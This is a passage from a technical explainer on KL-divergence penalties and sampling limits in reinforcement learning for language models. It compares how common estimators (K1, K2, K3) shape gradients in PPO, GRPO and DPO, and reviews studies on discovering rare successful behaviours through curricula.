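K1 and K3 both equal the reverse KL when averaged over the policy's own outputs. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less between samples than K1. The average of K2 approximates the reverse KL only when the policy and the reference are close.

Training depends on the gradient of the penalty, though, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. For each rollout, the algorithm finds the change in the weights that would raise log π(y), then moves the weights in that direction in proportion to a factor. With the reward alone, this factor is r(y). The penalty subtracts β times a second factor, called the push factor. Adding the same constant to every rollout's factor doesn't change the average update.

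The correct push factor follows from differentiating the KL sum:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ ∇π(y) [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1]

The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero and the "+ 1" drops out. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the remaining term is the average of log(π/π_ref) ∇log π over the policy's outputs. The correct push factor is therefore log(π/π_ref).

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, compare this factor with what common implementations produce:

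- **K1 in the reward.** The code computes K1 as a number and subtracts β times it from the reward. The push factor is log(π/π_ref), as it should be. Implementations of PPO, the algorithm long standard for training on human preferences, typically use this form.
- **K2 as a loss.** The code adds K2 to the quantity that training minimises and differentiates it. The derivative of half a square is the quantity itself, so the push factor is again log(π/π_ref). ProRL uses this form.
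- **K3 as a loss.** The derivative of π_ref/π is −(π_ref/π) ∇log π, and the logarithm contributes ∇log π, so the push factor is 1 − π_ref/π. GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, popularised this form.
- **K1 as a loss.** The reference drops out of the derivative, leaving a push factor of 1 for every rollout. This averages to zero, so there is no penalty at all.

The table compares the correct factor with the K3 factor.

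| Policy probability π | Reference probability π_ref | K1 in the reward, or K2 as a loss | K3 as a loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10⁻² | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 11.5 | about 1 |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 89.8 | about 1 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.1 | −4.6 | −99 |

With β = 0.1 and a reference probability of 10⁻⁶, the correct penalty subtracts 1.15 from the factor for this output, which is more than a reward of 1 adds. Using K3 as a loss subtracts only 0.1, and would subtract no more even if the output were far rarer under the reference. But the value of K3 is 10.5 at 10⁻⁶ and grows without limit as the reference probability falls, so a chart of the estimated KL can show a large penalty while its effect on the policy stays small.

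The factor in the last row is negative, so the penalty raises the output's probability. Used as a loss, K3 strongly raises the probability of outputs that the policy has nearly dropped, but only when the policy samples them.

Putting K3 in the reward causes a different error. The push factor is then K3 itself, which is never negative. In the last row it is 94.4, so the penalty pushes down an output that the policy already produces less often than the reference does. Shah and colleagues find that, of the four ways to place K1 or K3 in the reward or the loss, only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient for whole outputs.

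### K3 as a loss follows forward KL

The K3 gradient belongs to forward KL, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, prove in a few lines. The constant 1 in the push factor averages out. What remains is the average, over the policy's outputs, of −(π_ref/π) ∇log π. Writing the average as a sum cancels π:

−Σ π(y) (π_ref(y)/π(y)) ∇log π(y) = −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y)

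The right-hand side is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the forward KL defined earlier. Tang and Munos call this divergence "reverse" because it reverses the intended order. K3 has the value of KL(π‖π_ref) but the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) because differentiating it as a loss treats the sampled outputs as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which outputs the policy samples.

The two directions of KL have different best policies, most clearly when the model makes a single choice among whole outputs. Suppose every output in the reference's support earns 0 and one output outside it earns 1. Under reverse KL the best policy gives the new output probability 0. Under forward KL, let the policy give it probability q and share the remaining 1 − q among the other outputs in their reference proportions. Each of those outputs has its probability multiplied by 1 − q, so the forward KL is −ln(1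 − q). The objective is

q + β ln(1 − q)

The derivative of the net score with respect to q, the probability of the new output, is 1 − β/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 1 − β. The best policy therefore gives the new output probability 1 − β when β is below 1, and zero probability when β is 1 or more. With β = 0.1, the best policy produces the new output 90% of the time, and its net score is 0.67 after a penalty of 0.23.

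For general rewards, Tang and Munos give the forward-KL optimum as

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy also keeps more of the reference's failures. Suppose the reference succeeds half the time, success earns 1, failure earns 0 and β = 0.1. The forward-KL optimum still fails about 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.005% for reverse KL.

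All of this concerns the best policy. Training with K3 as a loss still never samples an output that has exactly zero probability under the policy.

### From one choice to many tokens

The result for a single choice does not apply to text, because training code applies K3 to each token separately. At each position, K3 follows the gradient of the forward KL between the two next-token distributions, but the preceding text comes from the policy rather than from the reference, as it would in the forward KL for whole outputs. Tang and Munos conclude that K3 as a token-level loss does not follow even part of the gradient of any established divergence between whole outputs. The optimum of 1 − β therefore does not describe what GRPO does to a long answer.

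An early token can also lead into text that is very unlikely under the reference model. The KL gradient for the whole output includes the early token's effect on these later KL terms, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that a loss computed separately on each token omits it. Liu and colleagues proved that K2 as a loss matches K1 in the reward, but their proof treats the whole response as one action, so the match fails when code applies K2 token by token.

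Suppose a method needs 20 steps, each a single token with a reference probability of 0.1. Training has raised each probability to 0.9 and left all other tokens unchanged. Each step adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the log-ratio, for a total of 43.9. The table shows the push on the first of the 20 tokens.

| Form of the penalty | Push factor | Push at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K1 in the reward, summed over the output | 43.9 | 4.4 |
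| K2 as a loss on each token | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| K3 as a loss on each token | 0.89 | 0.089 |

If a correct answer earns 1, the K1 penalty in the reward is larger than that 1 on this rollout, while the token-level losses barely reduce it. The same β can therefore mean a heavy penalty in one program and a light one in another. The odds formula fits training with K1 in the reward much better than it fits GRPO.

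The difference may be small when the policy stays close to the reference, because 1 − π_ref/π and log(π/π_ref) are then almost equal. Tang and Munos suggest that different divergences behave alike there but may differ in long training runs, where the policy moves further away.

### Corrections that restore the steeper penalty

Code often makes several updates from one batch, so the rollouts come from a slightly older policy, π_old. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects for this by multiplying K3 for each token by w = π/π_old. The correction also changes the push factor. Differentiating w × K3 gives one term from w and one from K3:

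w × K3 + w × (1 − π_ref/π) = w × log(π/π_ref)

The π_ref/π terms cancel and the logarithm returns. At π = 0.1 and π_ref = 10⁻⁶, the push factor is again 11.5, multiplied by w. The developers made the correction for the opposite case, to remove K3's very large push on tokens that the policy had made much rarer than the reference, which they blamed for unstable training. The correction works on each token separately, so it still leaves out the penalties on later tokens. The developers also report that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in areas such as mathematics.

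*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* derives the weights that give exact gradients for several forms of KL when the rollouts come from another policy. It also identifies K3 with the "unnormalized" KL, which adds Σπ_ref − Σπ to the ordinary formula. This term is zero when both sets of probabilities sum to 1.

The open-source training library verl lets users choose the gradient with a setting. With the option "k3", the code differentiates K3. With "k3+", it reports the value of K3 but uses the gradient of K2. The reason given in a code comment is that, of K1, K2 and K3, only K2 has the right gradient. The choice between "k3" and "k3+" determines whether the push on a very rare token has a limit.

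GRPO can also change the reward side of the objective. In its original form, it subtracts the prompt's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that with rewards of 0 and 1 and large groups of answers, this amounts to maximising 2 arcsin √p instead of the success probability p. The value of 2 arcsin √p rises from 0 when the policy never succeeds to π when it always does.

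Combined with an exact reverse-KL penalty, this would make much rarer successes worth adopting. Making a rare success certain would beat copying the reference whenever β ln(1/c) is below about 3.14, rather than below 1. For β = 0.1, the lower limit on c falls from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 44 trillion. The penalty would still be infinite if the reference probability were exactly zero. *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation, so this result does not apply to its version of GRPO.

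### A penalty with a deliberate cap

K3 as a loss limits the push on rare outputs by accident. Skew reverse KL does so by design, by comparing the policy with a mixture of the policy and the reference:

KL(π ‖ απ + (1 − α)π_ref)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. The mixture gives every output at least α times the policy's probability, so the ratio inside the logarithm is never above 1/α. The divergence is therefore at most ln(1/α) nats, even if the policy produces outputs that the reference never does. With α = 0.1, the cap is 2.3 nats. As α approaches zero, the cap grows without limit and the formula becomes ordinary reverse KL.

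Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) use this divergence in *CARE-RFT* because they think ordinary reverse KL discourages the improbable reasoning steps that training might usefully discover. They show that its push factor also has an upper limit of ln(1/α). There is no limit in the other direction, so the penalty still strongly discourages making a token much rarer than it is under the reference.

In the single-choice example, where only the unsupported output earns a reward, the best policy gives that output the following probabilities.

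| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Skew reverse KL, α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.9998 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When β is small, skew reverse KL lets the policy put almost all its probability on the new output because, unlike forward KL, it does not require the policy to keep many of the reference's other outputs.

Li and colleagues apply the cap to each token, so it helps most when a solution contains one very improbable step. If the reference gives a step a probability of one in a million and the policy gives it 0.9, the log-ratio is 13.7 under ordinary reverse KL and 2.3 with α = 0.1. For the method with 20 steps, each raised from 0.1 to 0.9, the total falls only from 43.9 to 32.2, because each step's log-ratio was already below the cap.

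### Preference training on a fixed dataset

Some methods for learning from human preferences generate no rollouts. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed collection of response pairs, each labelled with the one that a person preferred. Its derivation starts from the same objective, reward minus β times reverse KL. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives the reward in terms of that policy:

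r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

DPO assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The unknown β log Z cancels in that difference, so DPO can adjust the policy directly until its log-ratios match the preferences in the dataset, without a separate reward model.

Because of the cancellation, the DPO loss doesn't limit how much probability a policy gives to responses outside the dataset. Suppose the reference gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C. A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's, and β = 0.1. The best policy makes A e times as likely as B, so A, B and C have probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0. A policy with probabilities of 0.37, 0.13 and 0.5 has the same ratio between A and B. If the dataset contains only A and B, both policies have the same DPO loss, but the second produces C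 half the time and has infinite reverse KL.

Song, Swamy and colleagues prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that this can happen even under stricter conditions. In their example, the reference produces only two of three possible responses. The rewards implied by the trained policy are almost exactly right for those two, but a small error makes both slightly too improbable, and the leftover probability goes to the third. For example, if β = 0.1, Z = 1 and each implied reward is 0.01 too low, the third response gets 9.5% of the probability. They prove a similar result for a related method, Identity Preference Optimization.

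A softmax reference would give the third response a tiny positive probability, so the divergence would be finite. If that probability were 10⁻⁴⁰, producing the response 9.5% of the time would add about 8.5 nats to the divergence. DPO's loss would not reflect the increase, because it evaluates the policy only on responses in the dataset.

In reinforcement learning with rollouts, a policy that produces the third response 9.5% of the time soon samples it, and a correctly computed penalty then lowers its probability. Song and colleagues propose a hybrid method, HyPO, which keeps DPO's loss on the dataset and adds a reverse-KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy.

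Probability that moves outside the dataset can go to better or worse responses. A neural network generalises from the responses it trains on, and Song and colleagues show that under suitable conditions DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair while raising that of a better response outside the dataset. Without such generalisation, DPO can raise the probability of a worse response instead.

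## Why sampling limits discovery even without a penalty

With β at zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, however rare they are under the reference model. But training still has to find those outputs. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so its first rollouts will almost never include a behaviour with a tiny reference probability c.

### The wait for a first success

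Suppose each rollout on a prompt succeeds with probability c, and let W be the expected number of rollouts up to and including the first success. The search always uses one rollout. With probability 1 − c that rollout fails, and the search starts again:

W = 1 + (1 − c)W

Solving this gives W = 1/c, so a behaviour with c = 10⁻⁶ takes a million rollouts on average.

If a behaviour has probability c per rollout, the chance of sampling it at least once in n rollouts is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ, as with pass@k. If training visits a prompt 1,000 times and draws sixteen rollouts each time, a behaviour with c = 10⁻⁶ has a 1.6% chance of appearing. A 50% chance takes about 693,000 rollouts, or 43,000 visits, and a 95% chance takes about 3 million rollouts.

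Spreading the rollouts over many prompts has limited benefit. If a dataset contains 10,000 prompts of this kind, visiting each one once gives a 15% chance of at least one success, and a success provides a positive example only for its own prompt.

As with the penalty, c is the total probability of all outputs that show the behaviour, so a model can produce some correct proof after a few samples even when producing one particular proof would take an astronomical number.

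### Groups of rollouts with no signal

Until the policy samples a success, its failures do not guide it towards one. GRPO gives each rollout a score called an advantage, which is the rollout's reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all sixteen rollouts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards on that prompt do not change the weights. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 makes no difference, because the average becomes −1 too. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues note in *F-GRPO* (2026) that a group in which every rollout succeeds gives no signal either.

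A group is useful only if it mixes successes and failures. With success probability p and N rollouts, this happens with probability 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ. For N = 16:

| Success probability | Chance of a mixed group |
| --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0016% |
| 0.01 | 15% |
| 0.5 | above 99.99% |
| 0.99 | 15% |
| 0.9999 | 0.16% |

When a rare success appears, GRPO gives it a large weight because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A single success among sixteen rollouts has an advantage of nearly 4, compared with 1 for each success when half the group succeeds. This speeds up learning from a rare success but does not make one appear sooner.

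If the objective includes a KL penalty, a group of failures can still change the weights, but only by pulling the policy back towards the reference. An algorithm that subtracts no average and scores failures as −1 would lower the probability of the failures it sees, but this is a slow way to search. If training eliminated failures that made up 10% of the policy's outputs and spread their probability proportionally over the rest, a c of 10⁻⁶ would rise only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

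### Where the sampling limit overtakes the penalty

If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the odds formula shows that the penalty keeps the best policy's success rate below one half when c is under about exp(−1/β). The table compares this threshold with the number of rollouts on one prompt needed for an even chance of seeing a success that rare.

| Penalty weight β | Threshold c | Rollouts for an even chance |
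| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 15,000 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 340 million |
| 0.01 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2 × 10⁴³ |

At β = 0.1, the limits set by the penalty and by sampling roughly coincide for a prompt that receives 16,000 rollouts. At β = 0.01, they are far apart. The best policy would almost always produce a behaviour with c = 10⁻²⁰, but training would need about 10²⁰ rollouts to sample it once.

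The β at which the sampling and penalty limits coincide falls slowly as the number of rollouts grows. For n rollouts on a prompt, it is about 1/ln(1.44n), which is 0.1 for 16,000 rollouts and 0.047 for a billion. At β = 0.01, sampling is the tighter limit, so removing the penalty makes little difference to which behaviours training discovers by chance.

### Deliberate exploration

An algorithm could search for good outputs instead of waiting for them to appear by chance. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how much work this could save. They counted the outputs that the algorithm submits for a reward separately from those it draws from a model. In their framework, the algorithm reaches the model through a "sampling oracle", which returns an output on request, and it cannot inspect an output it has not sampled.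 Its goal is to bring the reward minus the KL penalty within a small error of the maximum.

Foster and colleagues assume that each output has a fixed list of d numbers, its features φ(y), and that every policy has the linear softmax form

π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β)

Here ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ is a weighted sum of the features, and training changes only the weights θ. This resembles training the last layer of a network with the rest frozen. The analysis also assumes that the best policy has this form.

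Their coverage coefficient, C_cov, is the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over all prompts and outputs. It measures how much more probable the best policy makes an output than the reference does. In the case of one rare behaviour with a reward of 1, the odds formula gives

C_cov ≈ 1 / (c + exp(−1/β))

At β = 0.01 this is about 1/c, the expected wait, for any c of practical interest. At β = 0.1 it is about 6,900 for c = 10⁻⁴ and 21,600 for c = 10⁻⁶, and it never exceeds exp(1/β), or about 22,000. Very rare outputs are no easier to find despite this ceiling, but the best penalised policy hardly uses them, so an algorithm can come close to the best value without finding them.

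The central theorem applies to algorithms guaranteed to work on every problem of this kind, when the maximum reward is 1 and there are at least 1/β³ features. Such an algorithm must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible outputs, which is infeasible for text, or draw a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to C_cov or exp(1/(2β)), whichever is smaller.

The proof uses a problem with a single good output that the reference rarely produces. An algorithm can find this output either by drawing about C_cov samples from the reference or by trying different weights θ until some policy produces it often. The second method works only if θ points almost exactly in the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of features.

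Deliberate exploration can still reduce the number of rewards needed. Online DPO, which repeatedly applies the DPO loss to fresh pairs from the current policy, may need about C_cov rewards because it relies on chance to produce a good output. XPO adds a bonus to the loss that encourages unfamiliar outputs, and it needs on the order of d²/ε² rewards to come within an error of ε, whatever the value of c. This works because every output's reward depends on the same d weights, so a modest number of varied examples is enough to predict the rest.

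Even if an algorithm can predict that an unseen output would score well, it still has to produce that output. Foster and colleagues prove that, under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, no algorithm that explores only with linear softmax policies can be efficient in both the number of reward queries and running time. This result applies to methods that change the training loss, such as XPO.

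The SpannerSampling algorithm draws many outputs from the reference and obtains a reward only when an output's features differ enough from those already collected. The number of rewards it needs therefore does not depend on C_cov, but the number of samples does. This helps when each reward requires a human judgment or a long program run. It helps little when a model can check answers easily but almost never writes a correct one.

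Even reducing the number of reward evaluations depends on having useful features. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) considers a reference model that samples uniformly from all binary strings of a given length, where the rewards of different strings are unrelated. An algorithm that receives rewards only for complete strings then needs a number of reward evaluations proportional to the coverage coefficient.

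### Searching one step at a time

A long output can be very rare even when no single step is. If the best policy at most doubles the probability of any next token, it can still make a 20-token output 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose computation depends on the largest such increase for one token, not for the whole output. A step can also be a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof.

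To do this, the algorithm must be able to restart from a partial output, and the best policy must have the linear softmax form at every token. The second condition is strong, because a policy that has this form over whole outputs may not have it at every token.

Rewarding each correct step can also keep the number of queries from growing exponentially with response length. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) compares rewards for final answers with rewards for steps, using a linear model and no KL penalty. Each prompt has one correct response of N tokens, with k possible tokens at each position. If the starting model gives the correct response with probability α, final-answer rewards can train it to do so reliably with a number of queries roughly proportional to 1/α. If the starting model is no better than random guessing, this number can grow as kᴺ.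 With a reward for each correct token, it grows as N × k. For 20 tokens with ten options each, kᴺ is 10²⁰ and N × k is 200, leaving out factors common to both.

Checking each step makes this search easier because the algorithm can keep a correct beginning and continue from it. But a program that checks steps is usually much harder to build than one that compares a final answer with the right one, because it has to determine whether an unfinished solution is on the right track.

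### How easier prompts can help

The strongest objection to the waiting-time calculation is that c can change during training. Foster and colleagues' hard case has only one prompt, whereas a language model uses the same weights for all its prompts. Learning to solve an easy problem can therefore raise the model's chance of solving a hard one before any rollout has solved it.

A method that needs 20 steps, each with a probability of 0.1, has a c of 10⁻²⁰, so no realistic number of rollouts would find it. The policy solves a two-step problem that uses the same kind of step once in 100 attempts, which is often enough to train on. If this training raises the probability of each step to 0.7 in every problem, the policy solves the 20-step problem about once in 1,250 attempts. At 0.9 it solves the problem 12% of the time, without ever having received a reward for it.

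Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved that sampling can limit discovery in a small transformer. Each prompt describes two chains of linked points and names a starting point, and the model has to reach the end of that point's chain. It earns a reward only for ending in the right place. If a fixed share of the training prompts start near the end, the model learns to follow the links one by one, in time that grows polynomially with the length of the chain, and this skill extends to longer routes. If every training prompt starts far from the end, the model barely changes even after an exponentially long time.

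Here the model learns nothing from the long problems, even though it often earns a reward on them. A model that jumps between the chains ends in the right place about half the time, and its success is almost no evidence that any particular step was correct. The proof uses exact average gradients, so drawing more rollouts would not solve the problem.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations. When they trained only on problems at difficulty level 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%. A mixture of levels 1 to 10, with no level-15 problems, still gave 91.6%, but training only on very simple problems did not work.

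The gaps between difficulty levels also matter. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that already knows single operations and must learn to apply a sequence of them in order. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as those from a program that checks answers. If the model trains only on long sequences, the initial gradient is exponentially small in their length. If it trains on a mixture in which each length is, say, twice the previous one, it progresses fairly smoothly from one length to the next. If the lengths are much further apart, it masters one and then gets almost no reward on the next for a long time before improving abruptly.

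In Huang, Wen and colleagues' theory, the model keeps improving during these plateaus because training on the shorter problems continues to make its steps more reliable, even after it has nearly mastered those problems. Like Ran-Milo and colleagues, they use exact average gradients. With GRPO and groups of sixteen, a problem that the model solves 99.99% of the time produces a group with both correct and incorrect answers only about once in 600 visits, so this improvement would come from rare, noisy updates.

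Developers can also direct training towards prompts that are currently useful. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the model's own performance to choose its training prompts. For a target error ε and a coverage requirement C, this lowers the number of rollouts from roughly C/ε to C + 1/ε, ignoring factors for the complexity of the model class. If C is 10,000 and the target error is 1%, the total falls from a million to 10,100. But the model still needs roughly C rollouts to get started. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) goes further by breaking long problems into shorter ones, training on those and combining the results.

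Success may still not spread to every hard prompt. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's model also shares its weights across prompts, yet their exponential lower bound still applies in the worst case. The evidence from training is mixed. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems with no success in 256 samples from the starting model became solvable during training. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), however, reports that separate training runs on problems of increasing difficulty produced clear gains only on the easier ones. Training directly on the hard problems helped little, and the model gradually forgot easy ones.

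### When training settles on a worse solution

In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) derived a condition for rewards on finished outputs to teach the right steps. In their theory, the model already has a set of operations and chooses one at each of S steps. A checker accepts or rejects the finished output, and the algorithm trains only on accepted outputs, with no KL penalty.

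What matters is the "task-advantage ratio", which compares the chance of success when the model chooses a given operation at a given step with the chance when it does not:

ρ = P(success | chooses the operation) / P(success | chooses another)

On average, training makes the operation more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training learns the correct sequence if, at each step, the correct operation has a ρ of at least 1 + α and every wrong operation has a ρ below 1, even as the policy improves. The number of updates needed grows with S² and with 1 + 1/α. It also depends on the lowest starting probability of a correct choice at any one step, but not on the much smaller probability of getting every step right.

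Repeated training on sampled successes works well when mistakes reduce the chance of success without ruling it out. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, the starting model gets each right with probability 0.1, and each mistake halves the chance that the checker accepts the result. The model produces a flawless solution with probability 10⁻²⁰, but the checker accepts a sampled solution with probability 0.55²⁰, or about 1 in 156,000. In accepted solutions, each step is correct 18% of the time instead of 10%. If training raises the model's accuracy on each step to 18%, success becomes about four times as common, and the next accepted solutions contain still fewer mistakes on average.

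The theorem's count includes only updates. The algorithm keeps sampling rollouts until it has a success to train on, so the count omits the 156,000 attempts needed for the first success. If a single mistake always led to rejection, the first success would take 10²⁰ attempts. The theory therefore gives a way around the rarity of perfect solutions only when imperfect ones sometimes succeed.

Even frequent successes can contain almost no information about which decisions were correct. In a parity problem, the model has to decide which bits of a string to multiply together, where each bit is 1 or −1, and the checker tests only the sign of the product. A wrong choice of bits gives the right sign half the time, so getting the decision about one bit right helps only if every other decision is also right. With 20 bits and random initial choices, getting one decision right raises the success rate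 by only about one part in 524,000 (ρ = 1 + 2⁻¹⁹).

Training can also move away from a better solution that it samples regularly. Barzilai and colleagues give an example with two equally common prompts, 1 and 2. The model must write two more numbers, each 1 or 2. Writing "1, 1" is correct for both prompts, while "2, 2" is correct only for prompt 1. The model chooses 1 with the same probability p₀ at both steps. If it writes 1 first, it succeeds when the second number is also 1, which has probability p₀. If it writes 2 first, it succeeds when the second number is 2 and the prompt is 1, which has probability (1 − p₀)/2. The ratio for choosing 1 is therefore

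ρ = 2p₀/(1 − p₀)

This is above 1 only if p₀ is above 1/3. Below that value, training converges to "2, 2" and succeeds half the time, although always writing "1, 1" would succeed every time. With p₀ = 0.3, the starting policy writes "1, 1" in 9% of its rollouts, so the better solution is easy to find by sampling. Training still moves away from it because "2, 2" accounts for more of the successes.

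Shared parameters cause this failure. In the example, the model's choice at each step does not depend on the prompt, so when "2, 2" succeeds on prompt 1, the model also produces it more often on prompt 2, where it is always wrong. A model that could choose separately for each prompt would learn to solve both.

### Rare correct outputs that a group misses

A prompt can also have several correct answers, some common and some rare. The best policy under the KL penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. Training may not preserve those proportions, because it draws only a small group of rollouts for each update.

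Plyusov and colleagues calculated how often an update changes the policy without having sampled a particular rare correct answer. Let μ be the probability of any correct answer and τ the probability of the rare one. With N rollouts, the chance is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The first term is the chance that the group misses the rare answer. The other two remove groups that give no signal, because every rollout is correct or every rollout fails. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the results are:

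| Group size | Chance of an update that misses the rare answer |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 49% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 32 | 72% |
| 256 | 8% |

Small groups of samples often give no training signal, so they leave the probability of a rare correct answer unchanged. Very large groups usually include the rare answer. Medium-sized groups, which are common because rollouts take a lot of compute, change the policy almost every time but seldom contain the rare answer. When such an update makes the sampled correct answers more probable, some of the added probability can come from correct answers that the group missed. The total probability of success can therefore rise while a rare method disappears.

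Plyusov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with 128,000 possible outputs, of which 10,000 were correct. Total success rose at every group size, but medium-sized groups concentrated it on a small part of the correct outputs. Pass@k could also fall in a maze task with only one correct path per prompt. One correct path could not have displaced another there, so training on some prompts must have made success on others less likely.

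F-GRPO multiplies each group's advantages by (1 − share correct)^γ, where γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 1 and groups of eight rollouts, a group with seven correct rollouts gets a weight of 0.125 and a group with one gets 0.875. Updates on problems the model already solves therefore displace less of the remaining probability. On Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, F-GRPO raised average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. A group with no correct rollouts still has advantages of zero, so F-GRPO can help preserve rare successes but does not directly make the first success come sooner.

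## Training experiments that vary the starting probability or the penalty

A better behaviour can be missing after training because the penalty outweighs its reward or because no rollout contained it. Experiments can separate these explanations by changing either the starting model's success rate or the penalty while keeping the other fixed.

### A task the starting model never solves

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a path-finding task with adjustable difficulty. Each problem describes a star-shaped graph, with several branches leading out from a central point. The prompt lists the connections between numbered points in jumbled order, and the model has to give the path from the centre to the tip of one branch. The model earns a reward only if the whole path is correct.

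The hard version has ten branches with ten points on each path, counting the centre, so the prompt lists 90 connections. A model that chose a branch at random and copied its points correctly would succeed 10% of the time. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never gave a correct answer, so choosing the right branch can't have been its only difficulty.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods:

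- **Dr. GRPO** is a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.
- **VinePPO** also scores each step of an answer. It completes the answer three times from just before the step and three times from just after it, and the step's score is the change in the success rate.
- **Rewarding Progress** scores steps in a similar way, but with completions from a different policy, called the prover. It adds these scores to the one for the final answer.
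- **Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning** aims for at least one success among N attempts, here eight, which should encourage more varied answers.

All four scored zero on the hard version throughout training but learned an easier version, with three branches and three points per path, which the starting model solved about 20% of the time.

The penalty probably didn't cause the failure. Its weight, β, was 0.001, except in best-of-N-aware training, where it fell from 0.1 to 0.001. At β = 0.001, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of success by exp(1,000), or about 10⁴³⁴. It would solve the hard version almost every time even if the starting model succeeded only once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts.

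The sampling limit was far tighter. With batches of 32, five rollouts per prompt and no more than 1,000 iterations, a Dr. GRPO run drew at most 160,000 rollouts. At a success rate below about 4 in a million, that many rollouts would more likely than not include no successes. The sampling temperature of 0.6 also made rare steps rarer, because it raises every token's probability to the power 1/0.6 before rescaling. A token that is 1,000 times less likely than the main alternative becomes 100,000 times less likely.

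The easy and hard versions differ in path length and number of branches as well as in starting success rate, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the sampling limit. The runs described below, which changed only the training data, come closer to doing so.

### Why scoring the steps did not help

VinePPO and Rewarding Progress both calculate a step's score from how often finished answers succeed. If every completion fails, both before and after the step, the score is zero. Scoring steps this way therefore has the same sampling limit as scoring whole answers.

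Prakash and Buvanesh also ran Rewarding Progress with provers that could solve the task. One, trained only on graphs with five branches and five points per path, solved about 65% of the hard problems. Another, trained on a mixture of those graphs and the hard ones, solved about 85%. About 50% of the step scores were no longer zero with the first prover, and about 60% with the second.

The policy still never solved a problem. Its answers often degenerated into characters or words repeated until they filled the available space. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the policy. A step that helps a prover reach a solution can be useless to a model that can't continue from it. A training signal was therefore not enough for the policy to solve problems, and this part of the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either the penalty or the sampling limit.

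### Which easier problems help

Prakash and Buvanesh got the model to solve the hard task by changing the training data, while keeping the algorithm and the penalty the same. They mixed the hard problems in equal parts with five-branch, five-point graphs and trained with ordinary Dr. GRPO. Before this change, the model had answered none of the hard problems correctly.

Adding other easy problems did not help. When the added graphs had only two branches, the model often explored two branches and then gave an answer, even on graphs with ten branches. When the added graphs had five branches but only two points on each path, the model learned to look up a single connection but not to turn back from a wrong branch. In both cases the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half.

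A mixture of all four kinds of graph also worked, and the training reward reached 1. Developers often can't know in advance which easier problems teach the right method, and including several levels of difficulty means they don't have to choose.

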